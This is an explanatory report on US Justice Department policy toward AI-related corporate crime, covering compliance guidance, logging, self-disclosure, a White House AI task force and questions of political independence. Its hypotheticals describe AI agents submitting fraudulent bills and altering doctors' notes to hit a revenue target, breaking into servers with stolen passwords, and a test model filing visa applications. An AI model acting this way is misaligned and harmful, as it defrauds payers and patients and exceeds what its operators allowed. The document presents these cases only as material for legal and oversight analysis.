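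Prosecutors have wide discretion not to use this rule. If they always used it, a company with 50,000 employees could face charges almost every year. A May 2025 department memorandum made individual criminals the "first priority" and recognized that not all corporate misconduct warrants prosecuting the company, according to Mondaq's *DOJ leaders affirm new approach to corporate criminal enforcement*. A company's compliance program is one of the factors prosecutors weigh when deciding whether to charge it as well.

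The program can also reduce a fine. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, a judge starts with a base amount, often the gain or loss from the crime, and multiplies it according to a culpability score. A company starts with five points, which gives a multiplier between 1 and 2. An effective compliance program subtracts three points, which lowers the multiplier to between 0.4 and 0.8. With a base of $10 million and no other adjustments, the recommended fine falls from $10–20 million to $4–8 million.

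Prosecutors may also require a company to pay for a monitor, an independent outsider who checks its conduct after the case ends. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a pro-business legal group, prosecutors should impose a monitor under the May 2025 memorandum only if they can't expect the company to build an effective program without one. A company whose controls already work therefore has a strong argument against a monitor. The memorandum also limits most agreements with companies to three years.

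### What the December guidance asks

Blanche addressed the nine-page memorandum to the heads of all department components and the US attorneys. It doesn't require any particular technology, testing method, recordkeeping procedure or compliance structure. It supplements the Justice Manual's section on corporate compliance programs and a longer list of questions from the Criminal Division, Robinson reported. The task force may revise it as the technology changes.

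Blanche began with criminal liability, and his position closely matches the analysis of Dana and the county server. Using AI does not change the elements of a crime, and a system's unexpected behavior does not by itself make the company guilty. But a company can't escape liability by handing a task to AI if responsible staff knowingly took part in the crime, or if they were willfully blind to it and the law treats willful blindness as sufficient.

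Weak controls don't prove criminal intent under most statutes. Blanche noted limited exceptions, including the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to run anti-money-laundering programs. A bank can commit a crime by willfully failing to maintain an adequate program, and TD Bank pleaded guilty over such failures in 2024. A bank that used an AI agent to screen for suspicious transfers and deliberately left it unchecked could therefore be charged with failing to maintain an adequate program.

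Prosecutors judging a compliance program are to ask whether it is well designed, whether it has enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. A company with a polished AI policy but only one compliance officer for 200 agents would do badly on resources. Tysen Duva, who heads the Criminal Division, had told a conference in October that boards and senior executives must approve ample funding for compliance, according to Appel (2026), in *ECI-CW TPRM 2026*. Smalley reported that prosecutors will also consider whether a company's leaders seem to understand the risks of AI and have set up suitable controls.

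The questions about delegation apply most directly to agents. Prosecutors should look at what the company permitted, who was responsible for oversight, and whether the controls were reasonable given the task's risks. An agent that books meeting rooms needs much less supervision than one that pays suppliers.

Blanche warned that technical permissions and instructions to "follow the law" don't make a compliance program effective by themselves. Permissions can keep an agent out of the payroll system, but an agent that needs to use the payments system can still pay the wrong person. An instruction in the agent's prompt to obey the law is worth having, like a similar line in an employee handbook, but someone still has to check what the agent does.

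The guidance is most specific about records. In Robinson's example, an agent changes the price of a supplier's contract, emails the supplier and books the order overnight without any employee's involvement. Prosecutors would ask whether independent staff could reconstruct those steps across the company's systems and those of outside firms, and whether the company could preserve the evidence once an investigation began.

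Blanche singled out zero data retention, an arrangement in which an AI provider, with some exceptions, doesn't store the customer's prompts or the model's outputs. Prosecutors should ask whether choosing it was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. A shop whose chatbot only answers questions about opening hours can probably manage without records. A company that wants to protect customers' privacy can have its provider store nothing while keeping its own secured copy.

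Weiss's statement in the press release is the clearest sign that the department wants real-time monitoring and independent testing. A company might monitor an agent by counting its payments and suspending it if the count suddenly doubles. For independent testing, it could ask people who didn't build the agent to try to make it misbehave. Blanche required no particular testing method, so a company could choose different checks, but it would have to explain why they suited the risk.

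Companies should also be ready to explain how managers learn of incidents and respond to them, according to Smalley. The guidance does not require them to report every incident to the government, but it encourages reporting, because detecting misconduct in time to fix and disclose it can "strongly support" a finding that the program worked. Prosecutors may even credit a program that failed to prevent the misconduct if the company gave AI appropriate attention and resources.

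The guidance covers companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Robinson and Smalley describe the same questions for all of them, so the expectations will depend on what each company controls. A developer can test its model and warn customers about dangerous behavior. A company that builds the model into a billing service decides what the AI agent can access and what the service records. A clinic that buys the service sets the agent's goals and can check the bills. If the billing service keeps the only log, the clinic's contract should entitle it to a copy.

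### What has changed since 2024

In September 2024 the Criminal Division added AI to its *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, the list of questions that prosecutors use in corporate cases. According to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks* (2024), prosecutors were already supposed to ask whether a company had assessed the risks of its technology and taken appropriate steps, and how much humans were involved. Law360's *DOJ Adds AI Risk To Corporate Compliance Program* quotes Nicole Argentieri, who then led the division, as saying that prosecutors would examine how companies manage AI risk "both in their business and in their compliance programs". The division kept the list after the change of administration, and Cleary Gottlieb's *Significant Developments to DOJ Enforcement Priorities* reports that officials continued to stress its importance.

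In 2024, the division was concerned, among other things, that an employee could use AI to produce false approvals and documents. It also asked what baseline of human decision-making a company used to assess its AI. That question works well when a person reads the AI's output before acting on it, but an agent may send 500 bills before anyone checks them. Blanche's questions about delegation and reconstructing events address this problem more directly.

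The attention to stored prompts and outputs is also new, but it extends a concern from 2023, when the Criminal Division told prosecutors to ask about employees' use of disappearing messages. Prompts were a natural addition because they can show what a manager wanted as clearly as text messages can.

The December guidance also has a wider reach than the 2024 questions, which came from one division, although prosecutors elsewhere used them too. The Attorney General issued the guidance to every US attorney. In it, the department also assured companies, for the first time in this form, that it would not treat an AI system's surprising behavior as proof of a crime.

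### Self-disclosure and the October 1 memorandum

A company that discovers a problem has to decide whether to tell the government, and in March 2026 the department published its first department-wide policy on that decision. The policy covers all corporate criminal cases except antitrust and sets up tiers based on how a company responds to misconduct, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

The department declines to prosecute a company that comes forward before the government finds out, cooperates fully and repairs the problem, provided there are no aggravating circumstances. The company must still give up its profits from the crime. A company that narrowly misses those conditions can get a non-prosecution agreement and a fine up to 75 percent below the bottom of the usual range. For other cooperative companies, the reduction is at most 50 percent. Prosecutors also consider improvements to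 the compliance program when they set the reduction and decide whether to require a monitor, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

Good AI records help a company both report misconduct and cooperate with prosecutors. A company can't report misconduct it hasn't detected, so monitoring affects whether it reaches the best tier. To get full credit for cooperating, it must also give prosecutors the relevant facts about the individuals involved. If an AI agent carried out the scheme, those facts may include who wrote its instructions and who received its warnings.

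The October 1 fraud-enforcement memorandum affects which cases prosecutors prioritize. Its factors include immigration offenses, Law360 reported, but for AI billing the important one is whether a case involves a government program such as Medicare. The Fraud Division's prosecutors must also follow the department's broader corporate enforcement policies, according to MLex, so a company they investigate should face the same AI questions as one investigated elsewhere in the department.

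Companies may have less time to come forward before a whistleblower does. The Fraud Division is creating a whistleblower program to encourage substantial tips about business fraud, according to *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo* (Appel, 2026). An employee who notices an AI agent behaving strangely could tell the government while executives are still discussing it.

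### A clinic chain with false bills

Suppose a chain of 30 clinics uses an AI agent to bill Medicare and private insurers. In February the chain's head of operations tells the agent to raise revenue per visit to the regional average. In March the agent starts billing 15-minute visits as 40-minute visits, and each false bill brings in about $120 too much.

In the first scenario, the chain has good controls. The agent can read doctors' notes but can't change them, and a human must approve unusually large bills. The chain keeps its own log of the agent's instructions and actions. A compliance officer who doesn't answer to the head of operations tests the agent every month with invented patients. On the ninth day of false billing, an alarm shows that the share of long visits has doubled. She switches the agent off that afternoon, after it has sent 1,900 false bills worth $228,000 in overpayments.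 Within a month the chain repays the insurers and tells the department.

The prosecutor looks first at what people knew. The instruction about revenue was careless, but it was not an instruction to submit false bills, and the log shows that nobody learned of them before the alarm, so there is probably no crime. The controls were imperfect because the monthly test came too late and the permissions let the agent choose the wrong code. But the monitoring worked, and the chain promptly fixed and disclosed the problem. The prosecutor would very likely close the case and leave the civil lawyers to recover any remaining money.

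Now suppose the chain gave the agent access to everything. The agent edits the doctors' notes to match its bills. The AI provider stores no prompts or outputs, and the chain keeps no log. In April a billing clerk emails the head of operations that the doctors can't be seeing so many patients for 40 minutes each. She replies, "Revenue finally looks right. Leave it alone." The false billing lasts 14 months and brings in $7.2 million from 60,000 bills.

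The clerk might report the fraud, or the government might find it without her. In June 2025 the department and the Department of Health and Human Services announced a Health Care Fraud Data Fusion Center that uses AI and data analysis to spot emerging schemes, according to the Orange County Bar Association's *The Big Squeeze* (2026). Thirty clinics whose doctors apparently work 19-hour days would stand out in that kind of analysis.

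The email exchange is the prosecutor's most important evidence. It suggests that the head of operations knew the bills were false or deliberately avoided finding out, and she let them continue as part of her job and to the chain's benefit. Under the 1909 rule, the chain can be guilty too. The missing log isn't a crime and doesn't prove her intent, but it hurts the chain. Without the log, the chain's lawyers can't show that the agent devised the false billing by itself, and investigators may need to interview doctors and patients to work out which visits were short.

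The chain might defend zero data retention by pointing to patients' privacy. The prosecutor could reply that the chain already stores medical records securely and could have kept the agent's log the same way. Because the government found the fraud first, the chain can no longer qualify for the best tier of the self-disclosure policy. The sentencing guidelines normally deny the three-point reduction when a senior executive condoned the crime. The prosecutor could reasonably seek a guilty plea or a deferred prosecution agreement, with a monitor, and would probably also charge the head of operations.

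Bad records could also help this chain, though. If the clerk had raised her concern by telephone and nobody remembered the call clearly, the prosecutor might be unable to prove that anyone knew. Under the December guidance, poor recordkeeping can hurt a company that prosecutors are able to charge. The guidance is much less useful against a company that they can't charge because its records are missing, unless someone destroyed the records to obstruct an investigation.

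### Predictability, or regulation by prosecution?

Compliance specialists quickly treated the guidance as a standard. The day after its release, the trade publication Compliance Week ran an article headlined *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect* (2026). Its summary described super intelligence as the department's term for "advanced AI", which could mislead companies whose ordinary software also falls under the term. Robinson advised readers to watch how prosecutors treat companies that delete data to comply with privacy laws, a fair concern for any clinic.

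Two weeks before the guidance, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised AI developers and deployers to review how they keep documents and to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. The advice concerned investigations by the new Congress as well as enforcement, but it looks even more sensible now that Blanche has called the voluntary White House accord informative. A prosecutor could ask why a company that signed the accord hadn't kept its promises. Smalley's report on the guidance quoted no company's response.

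Andrew Weissmann, a former federal prosecutor, objected that the department was plainly not applying the guidance to Nvidia, which he said had never had a chief compliance officer. He noted that no investigation of the company was publicly known. The guidance is a written list of questions that prosecutors use when they are already investigating a company, so his complaint is about whom they choose to investigate, which the guidance can't determine.

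Woodward's promise of predictability has been partly kept. A company now knows what prosecutors will ask, and that an agent's unexpected act won't by itself make the company criminally liable. It doesn't know which answers will be good enough, because the main tests are whether its controls were "reasonable" and its resources "appropriate". Foley's *DOJ Announces First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* describes another policy that promises predictability, and that policy at least ties specific benefits to specific conduct.

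Different offices may also interpret the same words differently. Lawyers at Gibson Dunn have warned that the Fraud Division's overlap with other offices could produce parallel investigations and "diverging viewpoints", according to Law360's *What DOJ Fraud Division Rule Resolves, And What It Doesn't*. A chain whose logs satisfy prosecutors in Ohio might not satisfy those in Florida.

Critics can use Blanche's own words to make the opposite objection, that the department is regulating AI through the threat of prosecution. In an April 2025 memorandum called "Ending Regulation By Prosecution", Blanche, then Deputy Attorney General, told prosecutors not to use criminal cases to impose rules on the cryptocurrency industry while regulators were doing that work. Now he has told prosecutors to examine companies' data retention settings, although no federal law generally requires companies to keep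 their AI prompts.

The department can answer that it won't charge anyone merely for lacking a log, since the controls affect the outcome only when prosecutors can prove a crime. That weakens the objection, but most companies settle, so a judge will rarely decide whether a prosecutor's view of "reasonable" controls was fair. Compliance lawyers also take such documents very seriously. The Volkov Law Group's *DOJ Updates Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, which covers the 2024 update, refers to their "talismanic significance." Many companies will keep more records because of the December guidance, and small firms will find that hardest to afford.

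The pressure to keep logs seems justified for an AI agent that can move money or bill the government, because without them nobody may be able to establish what it did. It is harder to justify for low-risk tools, but cautious lawyers may recommend the same logs for both. The department could reduce this problem through the decisions not to prosecute that it already publishes under its self-disclosure policy. When one involves AI, it could explain which controls persuaded it.

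## How does the task force work with the White House Super Intelligence Force?

The task force is the Justice Department's main link to the White House Force, which is collecting safety promises and incident reports from the largest AI companies. The White House Force has no known power to punish a company that breaks a promise. Prosecutors may be able to if the company also lied about it, so companies have reason to care how much information the two groups share.

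### Who leads the White House Force, and what can it do?

Trump announced the White House Force on social media on October 4, giving it the job of "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep America ahead in AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Early reports differed over who was in charge. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) put Clayton in the lead and also listed Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that Clayton and Ferguson were leading it together, and added the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and former White House AI czar David Sacks as members.

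In his statement in the November press release, which J News Network relayed, Blanche called Clayton "SI Force Chair". Stan described Michael as a vice chair and all four men as leaders. Ferguson therefore helps lead the group but probably ranks below Clayton. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2017 to 2020 and later led the US attorney's office in Manhattan, which brought the $129 million deepfake case. He knows corporate disclosure and criminal prosecution well. But as Director of National Intelligence, he oversees spy agencies and can't charge anyone with a crime.

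The day after the announcement, The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out that Trump had not said what powers the group would have. Press accounts of its charter don't mention any. A president can tell agencies to work together, but generally only Congress can authorize a body to issue subpoenas, impose fines or license products, so the White House Force must rely on the powers its members hold in their other jobs. For example, Ferguson's agency can demand documents from a company, and the Pentagon can put conditions in its contracts.

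The group adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government is responsible for. Gold reported that it also asked the President's council of science advisers to assess risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The last area is closest to the task force's work, since it presumably includes who should be held responsible when an AI agent breaks into a server by itself. According to a White House account, members didn't discuss any new laws or rules at that first meeting.

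### What can pass between the two groups?

Officials have not said publicly how the link works, including who attends the other group's meetings, what information the two groups exchange, and whether the White House Force can refer cases. Woodward and Weiss are the obvious people to attend. None of the White House Force members that the Associated Press and Ruberry named works for the Justice Department, which may be why Blanche wanted a formal link.

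The White House Force doesn't need special permission to refer a case, because any official can send prosecutors evidence of a crime. Prosecutors can decline to act on it, but they would find it harder to ignore a referral from a group that reports to the President's chief of staff than one from an FBI field office. Some of the Force's members come from agencies that already have a duty to report crimes. Under Executive Order 12333, intelligence agencies must report certain crimes they learn of to the Attorney General. The FTC must also send the Attorney General the facts when it has reason to believe that someone is liable for a criminal penalty under the law it enforces.

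The law restricts what prosecutors can send back. They can share grand jury evidence about foreign intelligence with intelligence and national security officials, and a law passed after the September 11 attacks generally requires the Attorney General to give the Director of National Intelligence any foreign intelligence found in a criminal investigation. If a grand jury in San Francisco heard that a Chinese agency had directed the theft of an American model, prosecutors could tell Clayton. They couldn't give him grand jury testimony about a clinic chain's false bills just because an AI agent had sent the bills.

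Since the 1970s, attorneys general have usually limited who at the White House may ask about a particular case and who in the department may answer. Under Eric Holder's 2009 rules, only the Attorney General and the Deputy could take a first question about a criminal case. The Associate could also take one about a civil case. Under those rules, Woodward could discuss a civil suit over billing software, but neither he nor Weiss could be the first to answer a question from Clayton about a criminal investigation of an AI company. These limits are department policy, so an Attorney General can change them.

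Much of the information the White House Force needs for its report doesn't concern individual defendants. The task force could tell it how many indictments this year involved cloned voices, which programs appeared most often, and how many cases prosecutors dropped because nobody had kept the logs. The notification rule should eventually provide some of those numbers, though not the number of dropped cases.

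### What did the companies promise in the accord?

Six companies signed the White House accord on September 29: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding".

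Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is quoted in IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026) explaining that, besides having internal controls, the companies would review risks internally, bring in outside auditors and evaluators, and have their boards independently review the auditors' reports. He called these measures "a start".

For example, a developer might have a control that stops its agents from using passwords they find online. The developer's safety team would check that the control works, and an outside auditor would try to get around it. If the auditor succeeded, the directors would read about it in the auditor's report, so they wouldn't have to rely on a summary from the executives who wanted to release the agent.

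The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House Force met the six companies. Each company must now form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor by December 31, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters reported that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also set a January date for board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They face no penalty for missing these deadlines.

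The deadlines are in an odd order, because a company has to hire its auditor a month before anyone has to settle the standards the auditor might check it against. An auditor can spend January learning how the company works, but a report written that early would mostly reflect the auditor's own idea of good controls. The company also chooses and pays its auditor. Companies do the same with financial auditors, but financial auditors need licenses, which AI safety auditors don't, and follow detailed professional standards.

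According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. He knows this model from the SEC, which supervises the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices stockbrokers. The Authority can put a dishonest broker out of business because Congress requires brokerage firms to belong to such an organization. Without a similar law, Meta could keep selling AI even if an AI body expelled it.

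The White House is also considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. That would require a new law or an agency that already has authority to impose such rules.

### What must companies report?

In the week of their first meeting, the leaders of the White House Force warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Michael is building a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and other problems. According to Stan, the White House Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications.

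No federal law generally requires AI developers to report such incidents to the White House Force, although the warning is worded like an order. A California law that took effect in January 2026 does require large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. Developers that don't report can face civil penalties.

Michael's system covers incidents that put a developer in very different legal positions. If hackers steal its model, the developer is the victim and will usually want the FBI's help. But if the developer's own agent has hacked someone else, its lawyers will worry that the incident report could become evidence against the developer.

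### How can a voluntary promise become a legal matter?

An imaginary developer, Northgate, sells four models and joins the accord. It promises to hire an outside auditor for all four by December 31, but runs short of time and gets an auditor for only one. Breaking this promise isn't illegal, so the government can only complain unless prosecutors are already judging Northgate's compliance program in another case.

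#### A false claim to customers

On January 4, Northgate writes on its website that an outside auditor checks every model it sells. The FTC can now act, because federal law forbids deceptive business practices. The agency has to show that the claim would probably mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions, but it doesn't have to prove that Northgate meant to deceive them.

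The wording of the claim matters. "We will hire an auditor" isn't a lie if Northgate meant it at the time and later failed to hire one, but "an auditor checks every model" is false on the day Northgate publishes it.

The FTC has enforced voluntary promises this way before. Under Privacy Shield, which began in 2016, American companies could choose to certify that they would protect Europeans' personal data to a certain standard. The FTC brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part.

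The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It typically negotiates an order, often lasting 20 years, and each later violation can cost the company more than $50,000. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 over its privacy claims and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. The Justice Department filed the 2019 case on the FTC's behalf. A similar case against an AI company would probably go through the Civil Division, which Woodward supervises.

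The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI is at a much earlier stage. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reported that later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received such demands too. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

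A subpoena doesn't mean the FTC has found a violation. A company can object to it, and the FTC then has to ask a court to enforce it. The agency may close the inquiry, negotiate an order or sue. It began this inquiry in the summer, so a broken promise under the September accord can't have prompted it. But the agency could compare what the companies have said since then with their internal documents.

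Ferguson's two jobs are an awkward combination. He helps lead a group that asks AI companies to be open about their mistakes, while his agency uses subpoenas to find out about mistakes at two companies that signed the accord.

#### A false claim to investors

Northgate next repeats its claim about auditors in a presentation to investors, who buy $500 million of its shares. The SEC can sue for securities fraud, and federal prosecutors can bring criminal charges if they can show that Northgate's executives deliberately lied. Securities fraud law applies to private companies too, as the Saniger indictment shows.

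Northgate's lawyers would argue that investors cared about revenue and hardly noticed the slide about audits. But the claim about all four models is as checkable as Saniger's automation rate, and investors who feared a costly accident could say they relied on it.

#### A false statement to the government

Northgate's head of safety then states on a form in Michael's reporting system that an auditor has reviewed all four models, knowing that this is false. A person who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement in a matter "within the jurisdiction" of the executive branch normally faces up to five years in prison. This applies even if the statement isn't under oath, and even though Northgate filed the form voluntarily.

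The defense could argue that the White House Force has no jurisdiction because it has no legal powers. The argument would probably fail, especially if the Pentagon runs the system as part of its official work. In *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), a man had falsely told the FBI that his wife had been kidnapped. The Supreme Court read "jurisdiction" broadly and held that the FBI's authority to investigate kidnappings was enough, even though it could not issue binding rulings about them.

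If reporting is voluntary, a head of safety who never fills in the form usually commits no crime, because hiding a fact from the government is generally a crime under this statute only if another law requires the person to disclose it. A federal appeals court relied on that principle in *United States v. Safavian* (2008) when it overturned the convictions of an official who had left facts out when asking for ethics advice. A false report can still be a crime, so a nervous lawyer would have an obvious reason to recommend silence.

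An FTC investigation can make it much riskier, legally, for an executive to conceal an incident. Joe Sullivan was Uber's security chief in 2016, when hackers stole data on millions of riders and drivers. The FTC was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach. Sullivan arranged to pay the hackers $100,000, had them sign nondisclosure agreements and kept the new breach from the agency. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony, and a judge later sentenced him to three years' probation. An executive at Anthropic or OpenAI who hid a safety incident that the FTC had asked about could face a similar charge.

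The Pentagon could buy Northgate's models and make outside audits a condition of the contract. Northgate would then risk triple damages under the False Claims Act if it knowingly billed for unaudited models while certifying that it had met the condition. Such contract terms are probably the simplest way for the administration to make parts of the accord binding without Congress, though only for companies that want the government's business.

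### Will companies report less if a prosecutor may read the report?

A single channel could give the task force the early warning that the notification rule doesn't provide. A developer might notice 300 accounts using the same jailbreak to write messages for fake investment schemes. It would tell Michael's office, which would tell Weiss, who would alert the FBI. Agents could then ask for the account records before the gang switches to another model. The developer would also have one office to contact, and the FBI would be less likely to ask it to leave the accounts open while the Pentagon tells it to close them.

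The same channel works badly when the developer's conduct is in doubt. Suppose its agent has broken into 12 county servers, and an engineer remembers that the agent tried stolen passwords during testing. That detail could help other developers fix their own agents, but a prosecutor could use it to argue that the company knew what its agent would do. The company's lawyers would probably cut the detail from the report or delay the report until they had interviewed everyone involved.

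Companies have little protection if they report anyway. Press accounts of the White House Force mention no promise of immunity or confidentiality. It is also unclear whether a report to Michael's office counts as self-disclosure under the Justice Department's policy. If it doesn't, a company could lose the policy's best terms by reporting to the Pentagon first. A careful lawyer would send the report to Michael's office and the Justice Department on the same day.

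The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 offers limited protection to a company that voluntarily gives the Department of Homeland Security information about the security of critical infrastructure and asks for protection. If the company acted in good faith, nobody can use the submission directly against it in a civil suit, but prosecutors can still use it in a criminal case. The act wouldn't protect a report that went only to the Pentagon. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold companies' trade secrets from the public, but it doesn't stop them from showing a report to a prosecutor.

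Employees who report problems also have uneven protection. Federal law forbids publicly traded companies from retaliating against staff who report securities fraud. An engineer who reports a dangerous model may not be reporting a crime, and no general federal law is known to protect her. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in 2025 that would protect such employees. California's incident reporting law protects some employees who work on safety at large developers.

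Aviation regulators dealt with the same problem in 1976 by having NASA collect pilots' reports of near misses. NASA, which can't punish pilots, removes names before sharing the lessons, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally won't use the reports against the people who filed them. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

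The White House Force could similarly send incident reports to an office with no enforcement role and let prosecutors see only those that suggest a deliberate crime. The Force would have to rely less on anonymity than NASA does, because there are hundreds of thousands of American pilots but only six companies in the accord. Anyone who followed the news would know which company's test model had applied for visas. AI companies would therefore need a written promise about how the government may use their reports, and an act of Congress would protect them better than a statement from Clayton.

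## Does the department have the independence and the staff for this work?

Attorney General Blanche defended Donald Trump in three of his four criminal cases, and Democrats argue that he still acts as Trump's lawyer. Other presidents have also chosen attorneys general who were close to them. John F. Kennedy appointed his brother, and Richard Nixon his campaign manager. But Blanche's ties to Trump could affect AI cases, because his department decides which ones to bring and some of the companies it might investigate are negotiating with the White House. The department has also lost about a quarter of the lawyers it had at the end of 2024.

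### The case against Blanche

House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *America Needs An Attorney General, Not Another Trump Consigliere* lists 15 complaints from Blanche's time as deputy and acting Attorney General. Some concern official acts on the record. In May 2026 the department settled Trump's lawsuit against the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) over leaked tax returns. Blanche set up a $1.776 billion fund for people who said the government had used the law as a weapon against them, and signed an addendum protecting Trump from tax audits.

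Critics disagree about how far the addendum goes. The Democrats call it a "Super Pardon" that protects Trump, his family and their businesses for life from any federal investigation. According to the *Fact Sheet on Todd Blanche's Devastating Leadership at the Justice Department* by Justice Connection, a network of former department employees, it bars the IRS from auditing their past tax returns. Even on the narrower reading, the promise Blanche signed is valuable to Trump, his former client.

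The most damaging evidence about the department's independence is a court's dismissal of the case against Kilmar Abrego Garcia as a vindictive prosecution, meaning one brought to punish someone for using their legal rights. Blanche and other leaders had reportedly pressed prosecutors in Nashville to charge Abrego Garcia, whom the government had wrongly deported to El Salvador. The court cited Blanche's statements, according to Justice Connection.

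Other complaints depend on motive, which is harder to prove. The Democrats call the April indictment of former FBI director James Comey "bogus". Comey had posted a photo of seashells spelling "86 47", which prosecutors read as a threat against the 47th president. Blanche answered that the department would always investigate such conduct. The department also closed an investigation into whether Tom Homan, Trump's border czar, had taken a $50,000 bribe. Blanche called the investigation "baseless", but critics and officials dispute why the department closed it.

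According to a February 2026 report, a top aide to Blanche had told the leaders of all 93 US attorneys' offices that Trump was their "chief client". For AI cases, this may matter more, because those offices will decide whether to bring most of the cases the task force coordinates. Justice Connection's *Documenting the Trump Administration’s Attacks* reports that Blanche also spoke at the Republican National Convention on September 9. Six days later, he told reporters that existing criminal laws cover AI.

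### How the administration has used other task forces

Critics also point to similar task forces. The prosecutors who run Joint Task Force Vanguard, the domestic terrorism group, reported directly to Blanche. Talking Points Memo had identified four of its cases by June. Two were against protesters, who opposed immigration raids in Minneapolis in one case and a police training center near Atlanta in the other. The other two were against a man accused of posting swastika flyers at a Jewish community complex and a man accused of threatening the Republican leader of the Senate. The department said Vanguard fights political violence and respects free speech. Four cases are too few to show a pattern, and two of them don't fit the accusation that Vanguard pursues only Trump's opponents.

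A task force against violent crime in Memphis came to be used for immigration arrests, often after routine traffic stops, according to WNYC's *In Memphis, an 'anti-crime' task force quietly turned into an ICE crackdown*. Groz (2026) argued in *Time on Task* that the administration has abused such groups to intervene in law enforcement across the country. The AI task force has no known agents of its own, so it can't easily repeat what happened in Memphis. The greater risk is that its targets will change, because "unlawful conduct" involving AI could include a protester's deepfake of an official.

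Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House Force, is also Director of National Intelligence. When his predecessor in that post, Tulsi Gabbard, published material on alleged misconduct by intelligence officials, the department formed a group to look for "potential next legal steps", according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Formation of Strike Force to Assess Evidence*. That precedent shows that an intelligence chief can start a politically charged inquiry without having any power to prosecute.

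### The defense

Blanche and his supporters say the previous administration politicized the department and that they are repairing it. In April he promised that the "weaponization" of the Biden years "will not happen again". He also told Congress in June that the compensation fund would not go ahead. Senator Dick Durbin said Blanche called the fund "a mistake" when they met in July, Law360 reported. The Democrats reply that he refused to put the cancellation in writing.

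Supporters also argue that the Constitution gives the executive power to an elected President, not to unelected career prosecutors. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court described decisions about investigations and prosecutions as part of the executive's exclusive authority and held that presidents may discuss them with the department. The norm that presidents stay out of individual cases comes mostly from policy and habit since Watergate.

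This is a good defense of a president who orders prosecutors to concentrate on AI fraud, but a much weaker defense of one who wants a particular company charged or spared, because a president can use a legal power unfairly.

### What this could mean for AI companies

Suppose FBI agents in San Francisco find signs that an AI developer lied to investors about its safety tests. That month, the developer's chief executive is at the White House negotiating the standards for internal controls due on January 31. The US attorney then drops the case, perhaps because the evidence was weak, or perhaps because someone in Washington intervened.

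Outsiders would have almost no way to tell whether political pressure had led prosecutors to decline a case. The department generally doesn't report declined investigations to courts and usually publishes only summary figures on them, according to ProPublica. The notification rule doesn't cover them either. Outsiders would find it just as hard to detect pressure if prosecutors kept a weak investigation open while the White House asked the same developer for a concession.

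Neither of the critics' lists includes an AI case, but both predate the task force. The department's two known actions on state AI laws both supported xAI, whose owner, SpaceX, signed the White House accord. Trump had already ordered the department to oppose such laws, and xAI happened to be the company that sued. That may explain the department's support, which could otherwise look like a favor to Elon Musk, a major Trump donor.

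The closest warning about the department's independence comes from its settlement with a technology company. In January 2025 the department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise from buying Juniper Networks, a rival maker of networking equipment, and it settled that June, shortly before trial. Roger Alford, an antitrust official whom the department fired after the settlement, said that in his opinion Stanley Woodward, one of the two men who now lead the AI task force, and a colleague had "perverted justice" in the case. His accusation remains unproven, and the department said it had settled on the merits. Abigail Slater, who ran the Antitrust Division, left in February 2026 after months of clashes with Blanche, partly over this merger.

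Even unfounded suspicion of favoritism does harm. Justice Connection says that in December 2025 Blanche told white-collar defense lawyers to stop criticizing the department if they wanted good deals for their clients. A lawyer who takes that seriously may advise an AI company to spend less on testing its agents and more on hiring people who know the President. Woodward has promised companies predictability, which depends on their believing that their controls will matter more than their connections.

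### How many people have left?

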